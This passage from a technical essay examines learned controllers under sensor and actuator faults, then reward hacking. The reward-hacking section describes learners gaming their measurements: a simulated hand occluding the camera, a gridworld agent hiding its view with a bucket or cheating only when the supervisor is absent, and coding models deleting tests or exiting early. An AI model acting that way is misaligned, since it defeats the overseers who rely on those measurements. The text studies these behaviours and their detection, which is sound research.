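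Voting can make false trips much rarer. If each sensor causes one false trip every ten years, two sensors that can each stop the plant will stop it about every five years. If two of three sensors must agree, and technicians repair a faulty one within a day, independent faults will cause a false trip once in several thousand years. If 10% of faults have a shared cause that affects several sensors at once, a false trip will happen about once a century. As the table showed, two-of-three voting only slightly reduces protection against real emergencies.

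Some bypasses are necessary for safety. After Three Mile Island, NRC told operators not to override automatic safety actions, yet the following year it required Haddam Neck to install an override. The two orders are consistent if the decision to allow an override depends on what protection remains. Stopping the injection pumps at Three Mile Island left the core without enough water. Closing Haddam Neck's block valve kept coolant in the reactor, and the self-actuated valves could still relieve the pressure if it really was too high.

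## Do learned controllers fail in the same way when their sensors mislead them?

Written rules and trained networks can respond differently to a false reading, so they may not make the same demands on an interlock.

### One false reading, two controllers

Suppose the gauge on the metered tank reads 0.9 m low and the target is 3.0 m. A written rule sets the inflow in proportion to the gap between the target and the reading, u = K(3.0 − y), where y is the reading and K is a fixed gain. The bias adds 0.9K to every command, and filling stops at a true level of 3.9 m. A network that has learned to fill the tank to 3.0 m receives the same readings and also stops at 3.9 m.

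The two can differ when a fault produces readings that nobody planned for. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a small network that balances a pendulum on a cart:

voltage / 10 = b₃ + W₃ max(0, b₂ + W₂ max(0, b₁ + W₁z))

Here z holds the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the speed of each. Training sets the W and b terms, and max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula divides the possible readings into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. Within one region, a sensor bias changes the command in proportion to the bias, as it does with the written rule. A larger or more unusual error can move the readings into a region with few training examples, where the rule may be poor.

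Suppose the tank's network also receives the inflow and the rate at which the level reading changes. In training, the reading always rose when liquid flowed in. If the gauge freezes at 2.1 m, the network receives a steady inflow with a steady level, a combination that never occurred in training. The written rule keeps the inflow at 0.9K until the tank overflows, which is wrong but predictable. The network might fill faster, slow down or stop, and engineers would have to test it to find out which.

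*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting inputs unlike those in training, includes a fault of this kind called a correlation break. A program shuffles some of the readings in time, so the sensors' values are no longer consistent with one another. Each sensor still gives ordinary values, so a range check on each one would pass them all.

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) gave false sensor readings to a trained walking controller on a simulated four-legged robot. When the gyroscope's turning rate was off by 0.3 radians per second, the robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 runs. With the same bias, a conventional controller that held the measured rate at zero would turn the robot in a full circle about every 21 seconds. An offset in one thigh joint's angle sensor made the robot drift sideways, and it walked properly in only 3 of 16 runs.

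Across 20 sensor faults and 640 runs, the robot walked as commanded in 259, stayed upright but missed the commanded speed or direction in 114, and fell in 267. The 114 misses are what one would expect from a controller steering towards a false value. The falls are harder to interpret because the researchers also pushed the robot in half the runs, and pushes and noise often made it fail even without a sensor fault.

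Few experiments give a learned and a conventional controller the same faulty sensor. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) comes close, testing controllers under noise, drift and blocked signals. A controller that combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan ahead, deviated least from the target. Reinforcement learning combined with PID, the standard industrial feedback rule, tracked the target accurately but responded more sharply around attacks. An adaptive controller and one based on a Koopman model (a linear approximation of nonlinear behaviour) strayed further from the target, especially under drift and blocked signals. Using a reward that favoured fast convergence made the learned controllers less resilient to noise and delay.

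Learned controllers may also be more exposed to sensor faults because they often use more sensors. In *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025), a drone had to balance a ball. The learned controller did worse than a PID controller when both had the same inputs, and it oscillated around the target. It beat PID only when it received the full state, so its advantage depended on readings that PID did not need.

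### Noisy, missing and displaced readings

A separate filter can remove much of the harm from noise without changing the network. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, Kong and Fresca (2026) trained a controller to calm the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional system that researchers use as a simple substitute for turbulence. They then moved the controller to a setting with weaker forcing, where the sensor signal was slightly smaller than the noise. Using the raw readings, it scored 134.98 on a measure of how strongly the system fluctuates, where lower is better. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method trained on the benchmark, scored 71.93.

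Kong and Fresca then placed a fixed linear observer, a predict-and-correct estimator, between the sensors and the controller. Each correction moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the noisy reading. This lowered the cost to 74.92, close to TD3's, without retraining the controller. On the metered tank, an observer with the same weighting would cut the noise to about 23% of its original size but pass on a constant bias in full. Kong and Fresca fitted the observer to noise-free data, which a simulator can supply but a working plant usually can't.

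Missing readings can do more harm than noisy ones. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) used imitation to train simulated robot arms to pick up a cube. The arms had colour cameras and depth cameras, which measure distance at each point in the image. They measured the noise and gaps in a real wrist camera's readings and reproduced each separately in the simulator. The table shows how much adding depth changed the success rate compared with colour images alone, for three image networks.

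| Depth images in training and testing | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal noise, no gaps | +9.9 to +10.0 |
| 20 times normal noise, no gaps | +5.6 to +11.0 |
| Normal noise, gaps in about a sixth of the wrist image | −1.3 to +1.8 |

The noise was independent at each pixel and averaged zero, so these results don't show how the arms would perform with a miscalibrated camera. When the researchers trained on complete depth images and introduced gaps only in testing, some arms did worse than those that never used depth images.

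A sensor in the wrong place can mislead a controller even if its readings are accurate. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on the same chaotic equation with eight sensors in fixed positions. They then shifted each sensor at random, typically by about 2% of the system's length, and tested ten of these layouts from 20 starting conditions each. The controllers performed markedly worse, although every sensor correctly measured the field at its new position.

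One of the networks received the new positions as an extra input, but its performance still fell. The positions had never varied during its training, so it could not have learned how to use them. Training the same network on many slightly different layouts made it much more robust, and the method also worked on simulated flow over a wing. The method assumes that somebody has measured the new positions, so a sensor that slipped unnoticed could still mislead the controller.

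Losing a sensor matters less if the others carry the same information, as the observability test predicts. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) removed the inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation, from a humanoid robot's walking controller. Trained without it, the robot still kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less robustly. The joint angles indicated how its feet stood on the ground. A version that also had no access to its previous commands failed to recover, probably because the difference between a commanded and a measured joint angle shows how hard the ground is pushing.

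Field tests give some further evidence that learned controllers can tolerate noisy perception. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a learned controller on a boat that collects floating waste. Noise in its perception doubled an angular error from 0.18 to 0.36 radians, but the boat still reached its targets. Combining stronger disturbances raised the error to 0.63 radians.

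### When a correct reading accompanies the right action

A controller trained by imitation can go wrong even when every reading is correct. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), part of a line of work that includes a 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues, gives the classic example. A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the images include the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, an indicator lights up and stays lit until the braking ends, so the network learns to brake when the indicator is lit. When the network drives, the indicator lights up only after the network has braked, so the network may fail to start braking or, once braking, fail to release the brake.

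Accuracy on the recordings would not reveal this problem. Suppose a recording lasts 1,000 seconds, with one decision a second, and the driver brakes on two occasions. A program that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the four moments when braking starts or stops. It is 99.6% accurate, even though it would never brake for a pedestrian.

Researchers call this causal confusion. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) recounts that de Haan and colleagues showed how inputs that don't cause the right action can make imitation worse, and proposed targeted interventions to find the inputs that do. In these interventions, researchers either let the controller act and observe the result, or ask an expert what to do. Ortega and colleagues later examined what happens when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't. In the expert's recordings, a past action is evidence of what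 the expert knew. A network trained only on those recordings can mistakenly treat its own past actions as the same kind of evidence. Training the network on the situations its own actions lead to can avoid this, at least with enough data.

The same risk arises when the operator checks the tank by eye, because the log omits that check. If the inlet in the log usually stays open once its status lamp is on, a network trained on that log may learn to keep the inlet open because the lamp is on.

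*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) demonstrates causal confusion on a real robot that takes books from a shelf. The robot should pull a book out sideways, or vertically if another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, a white background usually accompanied the sideways pull. The trained robot often pulled sideways when the background was white, even if a book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. The robot succeeded in only 44% of trials. A method called Cupid traced the failures to the demonstrations that had caused them, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84%. An alternative method wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book.

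Other remedies try to steer training away from misleading inputs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where a person looked while performing the task, which would help if the driver watched the pedestrian and not the dashboard, but not if the person acted on something outside the recording, such as the sound of a pump. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) instead learns which parts of the input to use. It outperformed its baseline and domain randomisation, which varies the simulated surroundings during training. But its encoded images contain 153,600 numbers, too many to try every combination of inputs.

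### Faults in the actuators

Much of the evidence that learned controllers tolerate faults involves broken motors, joints and thrusters rather than faulty sensors. Feedback can compensate for a failed thruster because correct readings still show the robot drifting off course, but if a position sensor is biased, feedback pushes the robot off course.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, studied a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. A faulty thruster could be weak, dead or stuck open, and the controller received no direct information about the fault. During training, some versions gave the true fault to the critic, which predicts future reward. This information is called privileged because the controller doesn't receive it when it runs. The table shows the success rates with four faulty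 thrusters.

| Version | Faults present from the start | Faults appear during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Trained with faults and memory, ordinary critic (best of four) | 4.0% | – |
| Critic knew the fault, no memory | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| Critic knew the fault, with memory | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Controller also told the fault while running | 82.4% | 75.5% |

The version without memory received only the robot's current position relative to the target, orientation and speeds, which are not enough to identify the faulty thruster. The critic must therefore have helped training find one set of responses that works for many faults. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez reach a similar conclusion and suggest that past motion may not reveal which thruster is stuck open. The robot moves in a plane, so its motion reveals only three quantities (force in two directions and torque),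 too few to identify constant errors in eight thrusters. But the controller can counteract the total unexplained force without knowing which thruster causes it.

Privileged information could help less with a sensor fault. On the metered tank, a critic with access to the gauge's bias could help train the controller to stop at a reading that leaves a safety margin, but not to detect the bias, because it can't be inferred from the readings.

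Memory was much more useful in *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), where a learned correction helped a robot arm work with a locked joint. For a joint that had never been locked during training, the uncorrected controller succeeded in 24.8% of simulated trials and the corrected one in 59.3%. Without a record of past commands and movements, the corrected controller succeeded in only 39.4%. The thruster controllers' listed inputs did not include past commands. This may explain part of the difference, because a controller can detect a locked joint much more easily if it can compare its commands with the resulting movements.

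Khoshnazar and colleagues also give good evidence that a learned controller can tolerate faults better than a conventional one. Their conventional baseline estimated which joints were responding and redistributed the movement among them, but it succeeded in only 32.9% of trials with the locked joint. It also reduced success on a healthy arm from 91.4% to 81.6%, compared with 90.8% for the learned correction. On a physical arm, the learned correction succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for another learned correction that did not treat each joint separately. The advantage does not extend to every fault, because the other learned correction did better in simulation when a joint was weak or had a restricted range.

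In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a learned controller recovered from considerable pushes after the rotors' thrust had changed in a way it had not been trained on. A model predictive controller failed almost every such test, but it assumed healthy rotors, which weakens the comparison. According to the paper, that controller would probably do much better if it also estimated the fault.

Some of this tolerance depends on good sensors. The correction for the locked joint relies on the difference between commanded and measured movement. A frozen joint sensor would create a similar difference on a healthy joint, and the arm might compensate for a lock that did not exist. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests a method that also infers faults from a history of the robot's own measurements, on a 68 kg four-legged robot whose joints lose power.

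*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction that learns while the robot runs. It improved simulated robots' performance by up to 66% under moderate faults in their actuators or dynamics. The correction compares each measured joint angle with the angle expected at that point in the movement. If the angle sensor were biased, the correction would keep adjusting for an error that wasn't there.

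### What training on faults assumes

Engineers can include sensor faults in training, but the network may learn to rely less on the sensor. Rasool and colleagues tested this by replacing the depth images with blank ones. This cut success by 35 to 52 percentage points for networks trained on depth images without gaps, but by only 3 to 18 points for those trained with gaps. The networks trained with gaps were less vulnerable to losing depth images, but they also gained almost nothing from them when they were available.

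The networks also received a mask that marked which depth values were missing. Filling each gap with the nearest valid value and marking it as a real measurement restored most of the benefit. In this task, a false status signal gave better results than an accurate one, but it would also hide the gaps from any later check that relied on the mask.

Faults simulated in training must also resemble those in the real system. Xu and Tran found a similar problem with simulated physics, though they did not test sensor faults. They trained one pendulum controller on a detailed model of their equipment and another on a simplified model. The controller trained on the simplified model balanced the pendulum in simulation, even on the detailed model, but failed on the real equipment. The only warning on the detailed model was that the cart moved slightly past its permitted range.

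Training on hardware avoids this mismatch, and extra laboratory instruments can provide privileged information. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, trained a controller to change the drag on a cylinder in a water channel by rotating the cylinder. It learned to increase drag by an average of 25.5% over ten training runs with detailed measurements of the flow, but by only 1.8% without them. For reducing drag, the measurements made little difference (32.4% with them, 31.4% without).

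The researchers then replayed the recorded rotations without any sensors, and drag still rose by 23.2%. The flow measurements had evidently mattered more for finding the strategy than for carrying it out. A fixed sequence avoids the risk of faulty sensor readings but can't respond to a change in the flow. The replays worked under closely matched conditions, after the water had settled for a minute.

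### Repairing readings outside the network

Another approach is to detect the faulty sensor and correct its reading before it reaches the network. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) combines this with training in which sensors randomly drop out. Its method measures how far the readings depart from a learned model's predictions and selects the more trustworthy sensors. In simulated driving with up to five failed sensors, it was consistently among the most robust methods tested. Such a method needs enough accurate sensors, and a shared fault could leave it with none.

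Ziegler and colleagues built a simpler model of their walking controller to work out which sensor was causing abnormal movements. For a sensor whose readings normally vary with each stride, their program substitutes the usual value for that point in the stride. For other sensors, it gradually estimates a bias and subtracts it. When the fault was diagnosed from earlier faulty runs, the repair raised the number of successful runs from 259 to 429 out of 640. If the faulty sensor had been known in advance, 451 runs would have succeeded. When the program had to detect the fault during the same run, 382 runs succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 64 fault-free runs.

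The gain on new faults may be smaller, because the researchers chose some of the faults after seeing how well early versions of the method handled them. On those faults, repair raised successful runs from 92 to 219 out of 288. On the others, it raised them from 167 to 210 out of 352.

A model could predict the controller's actions well and still diagnose its faults poorly. A second model predicted the actions almost as accurately as the first but identified only 5 of 37 faults, compared with 27 for the first. Repair based on the second model gave 277 successful runs, barely more than no repair.

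The repair also treats a lasting departure from normal readings as an error. Its bias estimate moves 1% of the way towards the observed difference at each step, or about 63% of the way in two seconds. If the program wrongly selected a healthy gyroscope for correction while the robot was turning, it would gradually subtract the true turning rate from the gyroscope's readings.

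## Can training on a sensor signal teach a controller to widen the gap?

If the reward comes from a sensor, a controller can learn to make the reading wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that changes the reading without changing the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. This differs from the error of a biased gyroscope or a blocked depth camera, which is present whatever the controller does.

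### A warm draught on the thermostat

Suppose a learned controller runs a room's heater and its adjustable air vents. Engineers want the room at 21°C and compute the reward from the thermostat on the wall:

reward = −|reading − 21| − 0.1 × energy

The controller can heat the whole room, or it can point a vent at the thermostat and leave the room cold.

| Action | Energy used | Thermostat | Room | Reward | Reward if it used the room's temperature |
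|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole room | 10 | 21°C | 21°C | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Blow warm air at the thermostat | 3 | 21°C | 17°C | −0.3 | −4.3 |

Early in training, the controller issues commands partly at random. Some of them send warm air past the thermostat, which raises the reward, and training makes those commands more likely. The controller can learn this without intending to deceive or having any concept of the room as separate from the thermostat.

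Changing the weights in this formula would not help. The reading error is zero for both actions, so increasing its penalty has no effect, and any positive penalty on energy use favours the vent. Without an energy penalty, the two actions score the same, so the formula still does not favour the warm room.

If somebody points the same vent at an ordinary thermostat, the warm air makes it switch the heater off while the room is at 17°C. But the thermostat follows a fixed rule, so it does not learn ways to cause this error.

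*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* defines reward hacking as a change in the controller's behaviour that raises the expected total of the measured reward and lowers the expected total of the intended reward. Switching from the heater to the vent meets this definition because it raises the measured total from −1.0 to −0.3 and lowers the intended total from −1.0 to −4.3.

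Researchers use rewards of this form for heating. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) penalizes its controller for a weighted sum of energy demand and the indoor temperature's distance from the comfort limits. But that temperature is a variable in a climate model, so the controller has no physical thermostat that it could warm instead of the room.

### Three results from 2017

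Researchers described several forms of this problem in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were looking for a way to train controllers on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network then learned a reward r̂ that explained the answers, using the formula

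P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals of r̂ over each clip. The controller trained on r̂ while people kept judging new clips.

The method worked well on many simulated tasks, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such stories, adds that people were judging the hand from a single viewpoint.

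Training allowed this because a false grasp that looks real on screen earns as much reward as a real one and takes much less skill. People who can't tell the two apart pick each about half the time, so the formula gives both grasps the same reward, R₁ = R₂. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting judgements throughout training keeps a controller from exploiting errors in the learned reward, but this works only if people can recognise the bad behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's account includes an animation of the false grasp but no count of how often it occurred, so it is best read as an illustration.

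*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the problem into small grid-based games. In one, a program waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the program stands there, as if wearing it over its head, every tomato looks watered. A second score, hidden from the program, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

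Two standard learning algorithms, each trained for a million steps, earned a high reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure because they had learned to alter their observations instead of watering the plants. A tomato left alone has about a 5% chance of staying watered through a 100-step game, so nearly the whole garden dries out while the reward stays at its maximum.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test could be called unfair, because nothing the program receives distinguishes the bucket from, say, a switch that turns on a sprinkler. They answer that designers of real systems often leave out something they care about, so the test should too. They also note that this weakness differs from others. If a controller handles unfamiliar conditions badly, it loses reward and further training tends to correct it, but a faulty reward creates no such pressure.

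In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out what a learner can achieve when some of its rewards are false. Their example is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Their first theorem resembles the earlier argument about two tanks with the same readings. Suppose every true reward lies between 0 and 1, and nothing is known about how the observed rewards relate to the true ones. Then for any world where each state s has true reward r(s), there is a mirror world with true rewards 1 − r(s) and the same observed rewards. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Learning therefore requires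 some assumption about where the observed reward can be wrong.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. This can happen even if the learner knows that only a few states have false rewards, because it may have no way to find out which ones.

They also ran a small experiment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and another gave a genuine 0.9. Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile, and ended up with an average observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.0085.

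### Detecting tampered measurements

A plant could compute a controller's reward from several instruments, but the controller might learn to affect all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies how to tell a real success from a false one when every measurement looks good.

They assume two kinds of data. In the trusted set, people understand each example well enough to know that the measurements match the truth. In the untrusted set, some examples may have faked measurements, and nobody knows which ones. For the heated room, the trusted set might cover a few weeks when a technician carried a thermometer around, and the untrusted set would cover everything after that.

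The task concerns only examples in which every measurement is positive. A detector scores each one, and its AUC measures how well it ranks real successes above fakes. The researchers know the true answers but withhold them from the detector during training.

In the simplest of the four datasets, each example is a short computer program about a diamond in a vault. One part of the program tries to protect the diamond, and another part, the robber, tries to steal it. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, earlier lines of code rig the shine and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

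The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict a rigged measurement correctly, the model may have to represent the rigging in its internal activity. Most of the proposed detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read this activity. One probe learns from examples in which the measurements disagree. A diamond is either present or absent, so if the shine test passes and the hardness test fails, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The hope is that the probe will also recognise interference that made every test pass.

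| Dataset | True outcome | Trusted examples | AUC for predicting single measurements | Result for detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Programs built from 29 simple templates | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in the story meets its profit target | Simply written stories | 0.92 | Three probes beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
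| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Texts with a separate set of conditions | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Programs of at most four lines | 0.77 | No new method beat the baselines |

A classifier trained on the true answers sets the performance ceiling. The paper's discussion says all the methods fell well short of it on the diamond dataset, but its summary says four came close. On the other datasets, a large gap clearly remained.

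These results are little evidence of whether controllers will tamper, because Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples by hand. They do suggest when detection is feasible, since the methods did worst where the model could barely predict the measurements. The last two datasets also contained no failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence, which the researchers consider unrealistic. A heating controller still learning to aim its vent would probably leave many such traces, for example a thermostat at 19°C in a room at 16°C.

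Later work on detecting anomalies from a model's internal activity has had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked very well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be useful where little is at stake.

The trusted data may also contain some tampering already. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this on an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes it give a wrong answer. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same pattern, one detector's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and another's from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different pattern made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for the technician with the thermometer, who might miss tampering on a few afternoons,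 although a classifier of small images is very different from a heating system.

### Evidence from robots, software and buildings

The most direct recent evidence about physical control comes from simulated robots. Besides the accelerometer fault in the first section, *Modification-Considering Value Learning* altered two other standard tasks. In one, a running robot received a bonus for moving fast with its front end close to the ground, to imitate the failure of an optical speed sensor. In the other, a robot arm got a one-time bonus of 50 for holding still in a small region for 15 frames, as if it had pressed a hidden button.

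Random movements rarely triggered any of these bonuses, but an ordinary learning algorithm still learned to exploit them in all three tasks, at the expense of the intended goal. A controller can therefore learn to exploit a fault that is hard to trigger by accident. As with the accelerometer fault, though, the researchers had built in the opportunity.

Exploits that nobody built in deliberately are easier to find in software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies language models that learn to repair programs and are rewarded when hidden tests pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct repair, much as a thermostat's reading is a proxy for the room's temperature. Known tricks include deleting or changing tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal that indicates success. The paper focuses on models that search the surrounding files for the official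 solution. A coding model can affect the measurements of its success much more easily than a valve controller can, because much of that evidence is on the computer where the model works.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem "a practical daily issue" and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task.

A field trial in a home shows that real buildings can have the gap a controller could exploit. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a learned controller worked from the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling unit, but it could act only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. The thermostat often switched the system off early because its own sensor had already reached the setpoint. The house then used less energy than the controller's model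 predicted, and the controller went on learning from biased data. These early stops came from a mismatch between the two sensors, like the passive faults in the previous section, and nothing suggests that the controller had learned to cause them.

The experiments that demonstrate learned exploitation all took place in simulations or software, and the detection research used text, code and images. The experiments show that training can find such behaviour where it is possible and rewarded, but they can't show how often those conditions exist in a working plant.

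### Can a plant controller reach its own sensors?

A controller that can only open and close a valve has no obvious way to tamper with anything. It can't edit a test file or put a bucket over a camera. This objection is probably correct for many industrial controllers.

Training on a sensor signal can teach a controller to widen the gap between the reading and the true state only if two permitted sequences of commands can give equally good readings but different true states, and the worse state is no harder to reach. If a heater warms the room evenly, no such pair exists, because the reading rises and falls with the room's temperature. Adding a movable vent that the controller can point at the sensor creates such a pair.

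A controller with few actuators may still be able to widen the gap, because it also chooses when to act. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating controller whose only action is to set a valve between 0% and 100% every five minutes. If the temperature sensor in such a system hung near the radiator, short bursts of heat could warm the sensor well before they warmed the room.

Industrial processes offer similar ways to change a reading without correcting the condition it is meant to measure. Once liquid covered the level transmitter at Texas City, heating the liquid lowered the reading. A learned controller rewarded for lowering that reading could have done so with the furnace, without draining the tower. A reward based on Three Mile Island's valve lamp would have been even easier to earn, because the controller would only have had to send the "close" signal.

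The answer depends largely on where training takes place. If the simulator gives a room a single temperature, which the thermostat reports exactly, the controller can't learn to warm the sensor alone because doing so is impossible there. This protects most controllers that stop learning before installation. For the same reason, good behaviour in the simulator is no evidence of how the controller would behave if it kept learning in a real room with draughts and corners.

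Simulators learned from data bring a related risk. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls such a model exploitable if it ranks one behaviour above another when the real environment would reverse the order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the controller can choose from a large set of behaviours, and derives the same result for imperfect rewards as a special case. For a small, finite set, certain conditions rule out reward hacking, but no such conditions rule out exploitation of the model. A controller can still avoid a milder version of exploitation by planning only a short way ahead.

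So the objection is strongest for a controller that has a few coarse actions and doesn't learn after installation. It weakens as the controller gains actuators, controls timing more finely, or trains on the real plant.

### Rewards, checks and permitted actions

The most direct remedy is to compute the reward from a measurement that the controller can't change without changing the true state. In the heated room, engineers could add a second thermometer far from the vents, but how they combine the two readings matters. If they use the average, a thermostat reading of 21°C and a far-corner reading of 17°C give 19°C. The reward falls to −2.3, and heating the room earns more. But the controller can blow harder until the thermostat reads 25°C, which brings the average to exactly 21°C. The trick then earns more than heating the room if it uses less than 10 units of energy.

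Using the larger of the two errors closes this loophole, because the far corner is still 4°C too cold regardless of the thermostat reading. But one broken thermometer can then dominate the reward.

Everitt and colleagues give a general condition under which cross-checking works. If at most q states corrupt what a learner observes, it can recover the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward from either a state known to be reliable or more than 2q other states. This is the same threshold as in the earlier section on faulty sensors, and it is also vulnerable to errors with a shared cause. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state's reward is visible only from that state, so no other observation can contradict the reading in the shower. The robot could, however, check that reading by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

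Extra instruments are often affordable for training even if a plant couldn't keep them permanently. The water-channel experiment in the previous section used laboratory flow measurements during training, but to speed up learning rather than to prevent cheating.

When no second measurement is available, engineers can change how the controller learns. *Modification-Considering Value Learning* tests each surprising new experience before using it. It trains one copy of the controller with the experience and one without, then scores both with a reward model learned from earlier data. It discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In all seven tasks, the controller's final performance was close to that of one trained on the true reward.

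The method needs initial data free of hacking, and in the robot tasks it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. A simpler version, which learned a reward model from the initial data and never updated it, did equally well in five of the seven tasks but failed where that model contained errors. In the tomato game, the filter worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the tomatoes' true condition, so it still depended on independent information about their condition.

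Everitt and colleagues tested a different idea, quantilisation, in which the learner picks at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If good options greatly outnumber false ones, it will usually pick a good one. With four good tiles and one false tile on their grid, this raised the average true reward from 0.009 to between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the cut-off. With only one good tile, the average was between 0.05 and 0.38, and individual runs varied widely. A plant operator might reasonably object to choosing a control strategy at random.

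Held-out checks measure the result separately, without changing the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises engineers to log the real task measures apart from the training reward, as the hidden score in the tomato game did. A thermometer in the far corner, read by a technician and never used in training, would reveal the vent trick at once. If the controller used the trick only a tenth of the time, 22 checks at random moments would have about a 90% chance of catching it.

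Such a check has to stay out of the reward, or at least be impossible for the controller to anticipate. In another game from Leike and colleagues, a program that takes a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The program could tell whether the supervisor was there, and both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Engineers can also undermine a check by using it to select controllers. If they train fifty and keep the one with the best thermometer readings, the thermometer has become part of what they optimise.

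A check also only reveals the problem, so someone still has to improve the reward and train the controller again. Checks are therefore a poor substitute for independent measurement, but they are useful alongside it because engineers can't be sure they have found every side path.

Restricting the controller's actions may be the easiest way to protect a building. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned part only adjusts the thermostat's setpoint within a comfortable range, and an ordinary PID loop operates the heating. Such a controller cannot aim a vent at the thermostat. If another heat source raised the thermostat's reading, the controller could still leave the room cold, but it would have little influence on the reading.

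Restricting what a controller can do does not fix a badly chosen reward. *From Data to Valves* does not reward its single-valve controller for keeping energy use below a target, because the controller could then earn reward by keeping the valve closed while the rooms went cold, even with an accurate temperature reading. Restrictions also rule out useful behaviour. Movable vents might really save energy by warming only the part of a room where people sit, but a controller limited to one setpoint cannot learn to do that.

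## What do road crashes show about automated driving that misjudges its surroundings?

Most experiments on learned controllers take place in simulators or laboratories, but automated cars use learned software on public roads, and their crashes leave detailed records. One of the best-documented crashes happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

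### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission, with many technical passages in Exponent's report blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and criticised their conclusions. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

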